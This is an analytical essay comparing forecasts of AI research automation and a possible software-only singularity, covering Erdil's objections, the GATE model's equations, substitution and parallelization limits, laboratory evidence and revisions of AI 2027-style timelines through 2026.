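Erdil could be right that office work is messy, and his forecast could still be decades too late if AI learned to do AI research first. A system that could improve AI would help build the systems that do everything else. In the extreme version, called the software-only singularity, AI takes over the research that improves its own algorithms, the better algorithms let the same chips run more and smarter AI researchers, and those researchers improve the algorithms again. Progress keeps accelerating even though there are few new chips and most of the economy works as it did before.

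Very short timelines usually depend on AI speeding up AI research. Erdil extrapolated Nvidia's revenue growth with no slowdown and got seven or eight years until remote work is automated, so anyone who expects it in two or three needs a reason for progress to speed up dramatically. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, list *AI 2027* and Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness* among the forecasts that rely on AI improving itself. As a small real example, they cite AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind AI agent that discovered algorithmic improvements that cut the time needed to train a language model by 1%.

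### Erdil's objections

Erdil thinks forecasters underestimate how hard a researcher's job is. They picture someone who writes code and reasons about experimental results, which AI already does fairly well, and leave out the messy detail of a real workplace. He therefore doesn't expect AI research to be much easier to automate than remote work in general.

He also thinks that research needs chips and data as well as thought, because new algorithms have to be tested. If a laboratory had many orders of magnitude more thinking but the same chips, its researchers would soon be waiting for experiments to finish.

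His remaining objection is that most of the important algorithms seem to work only in large models. Past software progress would then have depended on growth in computing power, because each generation of chips made new algorithms useful. If computing power stopped growing, there would be no reason to expect software to keep improving at its old rate.

Erdil calls these arguments "not very strong", and says that if they fail, a software-only singularity is about as likely as not. He puts the overall chance of one at about 10%. These estimates imply roughly a one-in-five chance that the objections fail.

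Erdil's 10% is the probability that, within the ten years after April 2025, algorithmic progress runs ten times as fast as before (a year's progress in about five weeks) for at least a few consecutive months, while the stock of computing power no more than doubles. The limit on computing power excludes very little, since at the recent growth rate of 2.6 times a year the stock needs almost nine months to double. The tenfold threshold is much more restrictive. It excludes a case where software progress triples in speed and stays there for years, even though that could automate remote work far sooner than Erdil expects.

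Erdil does expect automation to speed up further automation by paying for more chips and factories, but only once AI is doing much of the economy's work. That is too late to bring his date forward. In another 2025 essay, *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, he and Barnett argued that research contributes less to economic growth than people assume, and that AI able to do all of a researcher's job could also do most other jobs.

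The argument about value is sound, but it doesn't settle whether research will be automated before other work. Most of AI's value could come from ordinary labour even if automated research came first and made that labour possible. AI research produces better AI, so it may affect timelines far more than its share of the economy suggests. The case for multi-decade timelines depends on the claim that AI won't be able to do a researcher's whole job much before it can do other jobs, and on the bottlenecks that would remain if it could.

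### When software progress feeds on itself

In GATE's equation for software, the growth rate of software efficiency S is proportional to R^λ × S^(−φ), where R is research effort. Suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Software that is twice as efficient then runs twice as many AI researchers, so R rises in proportion to S:

growth rate of S = constant × S^λ × S^(−φ) = constant × S^(λ−φ)

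Progress runs away if the returns to research, λ/φ, exceed 1, because each improvement then makes the next one come faster. If the returns are below 1, the difficulty of finding new ideas grows faster than the number of researchers, and progress slows. Returns of 1.25 mean that each doubling of research effort eventually yields 1.25 doublings of efficiency, enough to run more than twice as many researchers.

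*GATE* takes the figure of 1.25 from a 2024 study by Erdil and colleagues, which covered fields such as computer vision and computer chess. The figure describes returns to researchers' effort, with λ at 0.4 and φ at 0.32. For research measured in dollars, *GATE* reduces λ to 0.14, which lowers the returns to 0.14 ÷ 0.32, or about 0.44.

The table shows what each choice implies. Every row starts from GATE's initial growth rate of 70% a year, compounded continuously, and omits the ceiling on software.

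| Research effort | Returns | Change in growth rate after a tenfold improvement | Time for a hundredfold improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grows with software, λ = 0.4 | 1.25 | 20% faster | 5.5 years |
| Grows with software, λ = 0.14 | 0.44 | 34% slower | 10 years |
| Constant spending, as GATE measures it | 0.44 | 52% slower | 15 years |

Even with returns of 1.25 (the top row), the growth rate becomes infinite only after 18 years. A faster explosion needs a large jump in research effort when AI first becomes able to do the work. If the effective number of researchers rose a thousandfold overnight, progress would immediately be 16 times as fast, and the 18 years would shrink to a little over one. So if the returns allow an explosion, its speed depends mostly on how many AI researchers a laboratory can run on the first day and how much they add.

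The evidence for returns above 1 is limited. Whitfill and Wu describe it as imperfect and mixed across fields. An estimate of 1.25 is also close enough to 1 that a modest error could reverse the conclusion.

### Why GATE cannot produce an explosion

In GATE, software progress slows unless research spending keeps rising steeply. To keep software improving at its initial 70% a year, the planner would have to increase spending almost fivefold every year. By the time software had become ten times as efficient, the yearly budget would be about 190 times its original size. With an exponent of 0.4, the budget would only have to be six times its original size.

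The starting budget for software research is $5 billion a year, and world output is $110 trillion. If the planner spent all of that output on software research, progress would be only about four times as fast. The tenfold acceleration in Erdil's estimate would take 14 million times the starting budget. If the calculation uses the exponent for researcher effort instead, the same acceleration would take about 300 times as much effort, which a laboratory could conceivably reach by running AI researchers on its own chips.

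With GATE's lower exponent, a 1% rise in spending buys only about 0.35% more research labour. This makes sense while laboratories are bidding for a few thousand human experts, since much of the extra money goes into higher salaries. It makes much less sense once AI does the research, because money then buys chips, and twice as many chips can run twice as many AI researchers. The *GATE* paper recommends lowering λ for users who believe that human researchers will remain a bottleneck, but the default λ is already lowered in this way and stays at 0.14 even after AI can do every task.

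Users can raise λ as high as 1, which makes rapid software progress affordable, but they can't make AI researchers an input to research. Better software still speeds up research only by making the world richer, and GATE applies every improvement across the economy at once. Potlogea and Ho acknowledge in a note that software could therefore improve by several orders of magnitude in a year only if the whole economy grew at absurd rates, for example by more than 1,000%. They conclude that a software explosion can't happen in GATE, "at least not as conceived in popular descriptions", in which AI improves rapidly while the economy hardly changes.

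The ceiling on software progress also matters. If algorithms had reached GATE's default limit, a factor of 10^4, overnight at the start of 2025, the largest training run would still have been 4.3 orders of magnitude short of the full-automation threshold, even with the full allowance for inference. With physical compute growing fivefold a year, closing that gap would take until early 2031. If the ceiling were 10^8, the highest value users can choose, and algorithms had reached it overnight, the remaining gap would take only five months to close. A forecaster who expects a software explosion therefore has to assume much more room for better algorithms than GATE's default allows.

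Greenblatt raised this issue when he reviewed the paper before its release. In Epoch AI's *Comments from Ryan*, he writes that the model makes "fatal assumptions" about the most important questions in an AI takeoff, and that these assumptions amount to ignoring superhuman AI. He names three such questions: how returns to software research fall as algorithms approach their limits, how more training makes AI a better researcher, and whether very capable AI could build chip factories faster or bypass today's chip supply chain.

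GATE does address the first, since its growth rates fall towards zero at the ceiling. Greenblatt is right about the other two. The model has no mechanism by which better-trained AI becomes better at research, and the cost of expanding chip production too quickly follows the same formula however capable AI becomes. Greenblatt, who spent about three hours on the review and skipped or skimmed some sections, was unsure whether changing the settings could fix the problem. It can't, because no setting adds the missing feedback loop between AI and AI research.

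GATE's default run is very fast because of a huge investment boom, not the software explosion that the usual argument for short timelines relies on. The run also does not support Erdil's scepticism about such an explosion, because GATE's developers excluded it through their choice of inputs rather than finding it unlikely.

### Whether researchers can replace chips

Returns of 1.25 are enough for an explosion only if more researchers can make up for a fixed supply of chips. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. Researchers and chips are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements, like the tasks in GATE, if it is below 1.

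Suppose researchers and chips matter equally at first, and the number of researchers rises a hundredfold while the number of chips stays the same. Total research effort then grows about 30-fold if σ is 2, tenfold if σ is 1, and just under twofold if σ is 0.5. In the last case, no number of added researchers could more than double it.

Whitfill and Wu work out what this means for an explosion. They assume an AI that can fully replace human researchers and hold the amount of hardware constant:

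- If σ is above 1, software progress explodes whenever the returns to research exceed 1.
- If σ is exactly 1, the returns have to exceed 1 after being multiplied by labour's share of research. With returns of 1.25, labour's share must be more than 80%.
- If σ is below 1, progress explodes only if ideas become easier to find as algorithms improve.

They consider the last condition implausible, since a constant number of human researchers could then cause an explosion without any help from AI.

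To estimate σ, they examined how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their resources between staff and research computing from 2014 to 2024, as computing became much cheaper relative to salaries. If the two are substitutes, a laboratory should shift its spending towards computing. If they are complements, it should buy somewhat more computing per person, but salaries should take a growing share of total spending.

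The laboratories shifted strongly towards computing, which gives a σ of 2.58, high enough for an explosion to be possible. But a researcher at a leading laboratory may need experiments close in size to the best current models, and those models kept growing. Whitfill and Wu therefore ran a second analysis that counts near-frontier experiments instead of operations, and it gave a σ of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra researchers would add nothing without more experiments.

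The two analyses disagree because, relative to salaries, computing operations became cheaper while near-frontier experiments became more expensive, since each experiment used so many more operations. In both cases, salaries fell as a share of spending. If laboratories spend more on something as it gets cheaper, they are substituting it for staff, but if they spend more on it even as it gets more expensive, they apparently can't do without it.

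There is some reason to prefer the second analysis. Adding the size of training runs to the equation completely changed the result, which shouldn't have happened if raw computing power were the right measure. But the data for the second analysis are worse. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research computing at most laboratories, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments the same every year, although that number is what they want to study. Epoch's later work found that final training runs take only a minority of research and development compute, which also suggests that one third is too low. Because there are only 27 observations from four companies, and the headcounts include sales and office staff, neither estimate is strong evidence.

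A researcher who can predict a large model's behaviour from an experiment a thousandth of its size can run a thousand times as many useful experiments on the same chips. Whitfill and Wu treat this skill as constant. If AI became better than people at such predictions, the shortage of chips would matter less. Erdil's point that some algorithms work only at large scale implies that the skill has limits, because small experiments can't reveal those algorithms' benefits.

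A newer model, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), omits experiments and examines when AI can replace the thinking that researchers do. It divides research into many complementary tasks, some of which only people can do. Technology can help by making AI researchers cheaper or by reducing the share of tasks that need a person. Making AI cheaper soon stops helping on its own, because the human tasks limit total output. Reducing their share has a much larger effect. If σ between tasks is 0.5, halving the human-only share quadruples the most that the same human staff can achieve with unlimited AI help. This is GATE's task bottleneck applied to a laboratory, and it supports Erdil's claim that the messy parts of the job matter.

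### Whether a million researchers can work at once

Even with full automation and plenty of chips, the pace of research would still be limited by how much of the work can be done in parallel, as Phil Trammell, Epoch's head of economics, explains in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026). A second identical factory doubles output, but a second research team adds little if it makes the same discovery as the first. Extra researchers help only if they can divide a problem into parts, work on them simultaneously and combine the results.

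Standard growth models assume that enough research input can make technology improve at any speed. In GATE's equation, for instance, enough money can make software improve at any speed. Trammell's counterexample is trying to double a robot factory's productivity within ten minutes. No number of today's engineers could do it, because they would have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over.

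AI research has similar sequences. More chips allow more experiments at once, but they can't speed up the steps within each one that have to happen in order. The researchers also have to learn from one another's results and avoid duplicating work. Trammell calls the tools that make this possible parallelization technology, and gives Anthropic's software for coordinating teams of agents as an example. Whether progress explodes then depends partly on how quickly these tools improve:

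- If they improve at least as fast as the research workforce grows, the usual condition on returns still decides the matter.
- If they improve more slowly than that but faster than technology in general, there is still an explosion, but a slower one.
- If they improve only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automated research may raise the growth rate once without making it accelerate forever.

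In this model, returns above 1 are therefore necessary but not sufficient for a software explosion. The exponent of 0.4 comes from chess programmers, and nobody knows whether it holds when a workforce grows several hundredfold in a few months.

AIs doing research would have some advantages over people. New copies can start with all of a colleague's knowledge and can read every experiment log, so Trammell expects a large one-time gain when AIs take over research. But copies of today's models share the same biases. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. Developers could make later systems more varied. They could also make each one a better researcher, which the limit on parallel work wouldn't prevent.

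Trammell thinks automated research will still probably cause a technological explosion, but that existing evidence is little help in predicting when. He proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem for a fixed time, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and recording the group size at which adding agents stops helping. The experiment would be cheap compared with a frontier training run, and its result could change timelines by years.

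### How much research AI can do

In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), Greenblatt raises his probability that AI research will be fully automated by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%. His main reason is that AI has become very good at large programming tasks whose results a computer can easily check. On two projects that would take a person years, agents completed what looked like three to twelve months of useful work almost unaided. They wrote tests and kept correcting their programs until the tests passed, so individual mistakes did little damage.

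Greenblatt's one test on AI research went less well. He asked agents to improve something that people had already optimised, and they made about as much progress as a strong professional would in a few days to a little over a week. They were poor at finding ideas and choosing between them, and spent most of their time making small adjustments or waiting for runs to finish. Most research at AI companies either needs expensive experiments or depends on judgement, which Greenblatt finds is improving substantially more slowly than other skills. To outperform top experts on research that needs costly experiments, AI would need research judgement at least as good as theirs, which he thinks is at least several years away at the current pace.

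This supports Erdil's first two objections, even though Greenblatt expects automation much sooner than Erdil does. Greenblatt draws a different conclusion because he doesn't think AI has to do the whole job. He says much current progress comes from fairly unimaginative engineering, so very fast AI engineers with mediocre judgement could speed it up a great deal while people supplied the ideas. Several years is also much shorter than 20 years.

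Researchers outside the AI companies have trouble judging how far AI research has been automated. *When AI Builds AI* (Newman, Khan and colleagues) describes a July 2025 workshop where discussion started from a disagreement over whether the growing use of AI in laboratories is a sign that full automation is coming or an ordinary extension of existing software tools. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) points out that most of the available data come from tests of AI's abilities, which may not reflect how much work AI takes over in practice.

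### Evidence from the laboratories

The most direct evidence comes from *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on one of Google's newest models, in which Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that its own AI progress had not sped up significantly. According to Decrypt's article *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...*, AI wrote most of the company's production code by then, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company's internal index of AI capability had risen at a steady rate. The model scored above that trend, which Google attributed to more computing power and greater investment by the company.

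Seven weeks later, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, seemed to say the opposite in an interview, calling recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The term here covers AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors, which is far from a loop that runs without people. An executive's remark is also weaker evidence than a measured trend.

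Both statements could still be true, because a moderate speed-up would be hard to see. If AI had doubled DeepMind's effective research effort, an exponent of 0.4 implies that its software would improve about 32% faster. If algorithms normally improve threefold a year and physical training compute grows fivefold, software accounts for about two-fifths of total progress, so total progress would be only 13% faster. That would add about two points a year to the normal 15 on Epoch's capabilities index. Ideas also become harder to find, so a steady rise in the index may require ever more research effort, some of which AI could be supplying.

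The October result is much stronger evidence against a large acceleration. A tenfold speed-up in software progress, as in Erdil's estimate, would have been impossible to miss. He predicted in 2025 that algorithmic progress wouldn't accelerate substantially until AI had automated much of the economy. At DeepMind, this was still correct 18 months later, even though AI was writing most of the code.

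Other evidence suggests that AI research has already begun to speed up. In July, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported evidence that AI had raised productivity in the code repository of OpenAI's Codex, a coding agent. More productive programming speeds up research only where programming was a bottleneck, and Greenblatt expects companies that automate programming to hit another bottleneck quickly.

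In November, the AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* sharply shortened the group's forecasts, mainly because of an estimate that AI was already accelerating research at one laboratory. Three months earlier, its *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) had reported better evidence and modeling but almost unchanged dates. The new estimate rightly concerns the speed of research rather than the amount of code. But it is an outside group's estimate for a single company, where people still direct the work and the supply of chips keeps growing. A speed-up there doesn't show that progress would keep accelerating without those conditions.

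## Why the dates differ from those of scenario forecasts

The AI Futures Project became known for *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario describing how AI might reach superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best people at every mental task, by the end of 2027. Erdil's essay, published about three weeks later, put the automation of remote work, a less demanding milestone, 18 years after the scenario's date for superintelligence.

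### How the scenario and its successor reach their dates

The 2027 date in *AI 2027* came more from judgement than from a model. In the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland recalls that 2027 was lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median for roughly human-level AI when the team began writing in early 2024. Kokotajlo thought AI was already good at most things except long tasks with many steps, so developers mainly had to train it for those. By publication his median had moved later, but the team kept the date because changing it would have meant a lot of rewriting and they still thought 2027 was close to the most likely single year.

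In the AI 2027 scenario, AI makes software progress 50% faster in early 2026 and comes close to automating all coding in early 2027. It then improves itself to superintelligence within about a year, and a boom in robots and factories follows in 2028. Erdil expects nearly the reverse order, with broad automation first and much faster research later.

The scenario's accompanying timeline model extended the trend in METR's time horizon to estimate when a superhuman coder would arrive. Such an AI would be as productive as a company whose programmers were all as good as its best one, worked 30 times as fast and had 30 copies each. With median settings, the model gave January 2027 if each doubling of the horizon was easier than the last, and September 2028 if not. Lifland distrusted the model enough to put his own median at 2030.

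The AI Futures Model of December 2025 starts from the same trend. Its users guess how long a coding task AI must be able to do to count as an Automated Coder, which is AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The model then projects when a company will have enough effective compute for AI to do such tasks, accounting for slower growth in chips and staff and for AI's contribution to research.

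The forecast date depends heavily on the assumed shape of the trend. An AI that beat people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon, so the forecasters expect each doubling to be easier than the last. According to the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's settings gave an Automated Coder in 2029, while a plain exponential gave 2034. With the four-month doubling time estimated from recent models, the exponential gave 2030.

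The model's next stage after coding is research taste, the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. AI that matches the best human researcher at both coding and research taste is a Superhuman AI Researcher, and a company that has it no longer needs human researchers. In the median case, better taste alone doesn't cause a software-only singularity, because each doubling of AI's boost to research takes 20% longer than the last, though in 38% of simulations the doublings speed up.

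| Forecast | Milestone | Starting trend | Compute required | Role of AI research | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI 2027 (April 2025) | Superhuman coder, then superintelligence | Length of coding tasks that AI can do | No fixed amount | Large effect before and after AI automates coding | 2027, as the most likely year |
| AI Futures Model (December 2025) | Automated Coder | Length of coding tasks that AI can do | The effective compute at which AI reaches a chosen task length | Small effect before the milestone, potentially huge afterwards | Late 2029 (Kokotajlo) or 2032 (Lifland) |
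| GATE's default run (March 2025) | Every task in the economy, including physical ones | Spending that a planner chooses | 10^36.5 eFLOP to train | More money speeds it up, but AI does none of it | 2034 |
| Erdil (April 2025) | Full automation of remote work | Nvidia's revenue, with a slowdown | Chips that match human brains, about 8 × 10^24 FLOP per second | 10% chance of a software-only singularity within ten years | About 2045 |

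GATE's date is close to Lifland's, even though AI does no research in GATE. A forecast of the early or middle 2030s therefore doesn't depend on AI improving itself, though a forecast of 2027 does.

### Milestones that could come decades apart

Erdil could accept an Automated Coder in 2029 without changing his date for remote work. He listed software engineering among the jobs that AI would automate early, and his late date depends on all the other work people do at a computer.

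The AI Futures Project's nearest equivalent to his milestone is Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, a higher standard than most remote jobs require. *Broad Timelines*, a 2026 Forethought essay by Toby Ord, gives Kokotajlo's median for it as 2030. Comparing similar milestones therefore narrows the 18-year gap between the scenario and Erdil's essay by only about three years.

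Part of those three years also comes from comparing different statistics. The scenario used the most likely year, while Erdil gave a median, the date by which he thought the event had an even chance of happening. Such forecasts have a long tail of late dates, so the median falls after the most likely year. For example, Kokotajlo's most likely year was 2028, but he gave the milestone only a 27% chance of arriving by then and a 10% chance of taking more than 25 years.

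A comparison from 2023 avoids the problem of definitions because Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil all estimated when AI would be able to replace 99% of the jobs that were then fully remote. Kokotajlo's median was 2027, Erdil's was around 2063, and Cotra's was in between. By the time Ord wrote, Kokotajlo's date had moved three years later, to 2030, and Erdil's had moved 18 years earlier, to 2045. This narrowed the gap from 36 years to 15, although the milestones no longer matched exactly.

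### The debate between Erdil and Barnett

Another milestone is economic growth. In *Is it 3 Years, or 3 Decades Away?*, a podcast Epoch released on 28 March 2025, Erdil and Barnett (2025) discussed when American growth would exceed 5% a year for a couple of years in a row. Erdil's median was about 35 years away, or 2060, and Barnett's was 10 to 15 years away, between 2035 and 2040. Barnett thought the two of them were near opposite ends of the range of views at Epoch, and that Amodei's timeline was shorter than his own by about as much as his own was shorter than Erdil's.

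Barnett's own dates depend heavily on the milestone. He expected that within 10 to 15 years, or sooner, AI would have the abilities needed for 30% growth, but his median for the growth itself was 20 years or slightly more. Even if AI matched people at everything and was cheap to run, he was only 70 to 80% sure that growth would reach 30%.

In the same conversation, Erdil predicted that AI able to do any remote job was about 30 years away and would arrive only five years before 5% growth. Subtracting his April date for remote work, 2045, from his March date for growth gives a gap of 15 years, but this mixes forecasts made a month apart, and he may have brought both dates forward by April.

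Barnett asked why Erdil didn't move all the way to shorter timelines, since his revisions kept going in that direction. Erdil said he hadn't revised his views often enough to see a bias. Before he studied AI, he might have guessed that 30% growth was 200 years away. He considered his revenue forecast his most informative mistake. In 2023 he thought leading laboratories might earn $30 billion or $100 billion a year in ten years, but by March 2025 he expected this by 2028 or 2029.

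Erdil saw no trend in AI's ability to act on plans that was clear enough to extrapolate, so he started from how much useful computation evolution might have needed to produce such skills. That method gives a very wide range of dates, many of them late, which makes the median later. Both men thought the next ten years were more likely to bring a transformation than any later decade, because computing power couldn't keep growing so fast.

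The AI Futures Project, by contrast, treats the trend on METR's coding tasks as a usable guide to much the same ability. There are good reasons for caution. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, points out that the people METR times are new to the code they work on. Someone who knew it well might need as little as a tenth of the time, which would make AI's horizon look much shorter. When AI succeeds in half of its attempts at tasks of a given length, it typically never completes about a third of them. Kokotajlo himself was "quite nervous about relying so much" on the trend.

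### How much each assumption explains

The slowdown in revenue growth that Erdil expects could account for most of the 15 years between Kokotajlo's date of 2030 and Erdil's of 2045. Without it, Erdil's extrapolation reaches the value of remote work around 2032, so the slowdown adds 12 or 13 years. The AI Futures Project made a similar calculation without a slowdown in December 2025. It extrapolated frontier AI companies' revenue, then about $20 billion a year and growing 4.1-fold annually, and reached $100 trillion around the end of 2031, almost the same date as Erdil's extrapolation without the slowdown.

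But the answer is different if we change Erdil's view of AI research first. If his objections to a software-only singularity failed, he would give about even odds of one happening within ten years. If the singularity then quickly led to the automation of remote work, his median would be 2035 or earlier. AI research would then account for at least ten of the 15 years, and the slowdown for five or fewer.

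The evidence can't show which division is right, because the assumptions depend on one another. If AI took over AI research, it might soon learn the skills that other jobs require, and revenue growth would be less likely to slow. If AI remained unable to learn those skills, people would still have to do parts of AI research, and customers would have less reason to replace their staff.

Kokotajlo agrees that AI may lack something important. In December 2025 he thought two limitations especially plausible: AI might be unable to keep learning on the job, and it might need far more data than people do. But he doubted that either had to be solved before AI research could be automated, and he expected automated research to solve them soon afterwards. Erdil thinks too much of a researcher's job depends on the missing skills for AI research to be automated first.

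Slower growth in compute could be a simpler explanation for the whole gap between GATE's date and Erdil's. If effective training compute keeps growing at its recent rate, it will reach GATE's default threshold around 2035. At the slower rate that Cotra and Davidson had expected, it would get there in 2044, almost exactly Erdil's date. A higher threshold could also explain the whole gap, and Erdil's argument supports both explanations.

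### How the dates have moved

The next table lists the main forecasts in order of publication. All are medians except the last row, which gives the year the forecasters thought the milestone would probably arrive.

| Date of statement | Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Erdil | AI can do any remote job | About 2063 |
| 28 March 2025 | Erdil | AI can do any remote job | About 2055 |
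| 28 March 2025 | Erdil | American growth above 5% a year | About 2060 |
| 28 March 2025 | Barnett | American growth above 5% a year | 2035 to 2040 |
| 3 April 2025 | Lifland | Superhuman coder | 2030 |
| 17 April 2025 | Erdil and Besiroglu | Human-level AI | 2045 or later |
| 26 April 2025 | Erdil | Full automation of remote work | About 2045 |
| 30 December 2025 | Kokotajlo | Automated Coder | Late 2029 |
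| 30 December 2025 | Lifland | Automated Coder | 2032 |
| 2 April 2026 | Kokotajlo | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 |
| 2 April 2026 | Lifland | Automated Coder | Mid-2030 |
| 10 November 2026 | Lifland, Kokotajlo and their co-authors | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 |

The date for a superhuman coder moved from January 2027 in the original model to December 2031 in the new one. The AI Futures Project attributes about two of the five years to a smaller boost from AI research before the milestone. The old model left out the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, and it overestimated how much early AI systems would help, partly because of a programming error. Slower growth in computing power and staff added about a year, and the need for computing power to run experiments added about another. New estimates of other settings, mostly for the time horizon, added the remaining year.

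Corrections to the model therefore moved the date more than new evidence did. Several of these corrections resemble objections Erdil raised in April, especially that research needs chips as well as thought. The new date was still more than a decade earlier than his.

The dates then moved earlier. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) shortened the estimated doubling time of the time horizon from 5.5 months to 4 for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Lifland. Kokotajlo also lowered the time horizon he required of an Automated Coder from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At four months per doubling, that change brings his date forward by about six months, so a good part of his revision came from the lower requirement rather than faster progress.

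In August, *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* added a method based on how much AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. Kokotajlo estimated that AI made them twice as fast, that the gain above normal speed doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would make them 20 times as fast. The gain then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes just over four doublings, or until the spring of 2028. The starting value is disputed. Anthropic's staff had reported a fourfold speed-up, but METR had measured between 4% and 20% in a study it thought underestimated the effect. If the true figure were 20%, Kokotajlo's other numbers would give the spring of 2029, only a year later.

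The AI Futures Project found that this method, the time horizon and AI revenue all gave similar dates, and it shortened its forecasts only slightly. It also made explicit its assumption in these forecasts that development would go as fast as technology allowed, with no government or company deliberately slowing it.

The November revision was much larger. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused roughly 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) concluded that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, about five months ahead of the pace in *AI 2027*. Even in Kokotajlo's August forecast, the chance of such a speed-up by November was less than 4%.

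Simple extrapolations of the new evidence put the arrival of a Superhuman AI Researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028. The full model, restricted to simulations that matched the speed-up, put it in February 2027. The forecasters gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI would be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028, almost two decades before Erdil's date. They published quickly and warned that the modeling might contain errors. Their conclusion also depends heavily on METR's central estimate. At the low end of METR's range, AI would account for a factor of only about 1.2 in the acceleration.

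Tadepalli (2026) largely endorsed METR's findings in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* but objected to this use of them. METR's evidence is about automating AI research, but people with long timelines usually doubt the next step, from a superhuman AI researcher to AI that matches experts in every field, because it may require data that is hard to collect outside AI research. Tadepalli also thought that more computing power for experiments had probably contributed to Anthropic's acceleration.

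Tadepalli's main objection is compatible with Erdil's late date even if AI soon does all AI research. But METR's figure of a 1.7-times speed-up, if correct, would be evidence against Erdil's prediction that algorithms wouldn't improve substantially faster until AI had automated much of the economy.

Erdil's dates in the table are from spring 2025, before coding agents took off, so comparing them with forecasts from November 2026 may exaggerate the disagreement. Besiroglu gave his date of 2045 or later in an interview with Patel. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) compares forecasts by Erdil, Besiroglu and other researchers since 2023. Among them, Besiroglu was one of the few who did not shorten their timelines between 2023 and 2025, and everyone who revised a forecast between January and April 2026 moved it earlier.

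Anson Ho, a current Epoch employee, estimated in February 2026 that his job would last only a few years beyond 2029. His estimate covers just one remote job, but it is closer to Barnett's view than to Erdil's. Patel has also changed his forecast. His median for AI that could learn any white-collar job as easily as a person had been 2032. By November 2026 he expected superintelligence by 2030, according to *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a round-up of reactions to METR's report that also describes many sceptics.

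### Scoring the forecasts

In October 2026, Todd compared 18 months of forecasts with what had happened. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI the most, and AI experts had also underestimated it. Only the heads of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, and then only slightly. Things they expected in six months tended to take six to 18 months.

Todd's forecasts from August 2025 were more aggressive than most but still too low. He had expected AI to solve 32% of FrontierMath problems by the end of 2026, but models reached 94% in September. The forecasts in *AI 2027* did better. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in February that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. By August their group put it at 70 to 90%.

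The errors were smaller over a shorter period. When Epoch AI scored forecasts for the end of 2025, the median forecast was almost exactly right on FrontierMath and RE-Bench, a test of AI research tasks, and fairly close on tests of programming and computer use. It was far too low only on Cybench, a cybersecurity test, where forecasters had expected 62% and models scored 82%.

Revenue is the most direct evidence against the long-timeline case. Even *AI 2027* forecast that the largest AI company would earn only $38 billion a year by September 2026, when Anthropic's annualized revenue was around $65 billion. That figure is also well within the range that Erdil, in 2023, expected only after ten years.

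Todd says that in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress since 2024 would last. He often predicted something halfway between the old trend and the new one, and the new one continued. Erdil likewise places his revenue curve between a fast trend and a slow one, so he could be making the same mistake. But he expects most of the slowdown to happen over many years, and 18 months of rapid growth can't rule that out.

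Progress in mathematics is another reason to distrust distant dates. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median estimate of about 2054 for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. If the solution holds up, the median estimate was about 28 years too late. The result fits Erdil's view that AI would master mathematics early, though he also underestimated how quickly it would progress.

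The scores are much weaker evidence about messy work, because most of the forecasts concerned tests with clear answers. Forecasters expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%, but assisting with a task is much less than taking over a job. Most forecasters, like Erdil, correctly expected no large effects on employment and economic growth by late 2026, so that year's ordinary growth is no evidence for his timeline over a shorter one.
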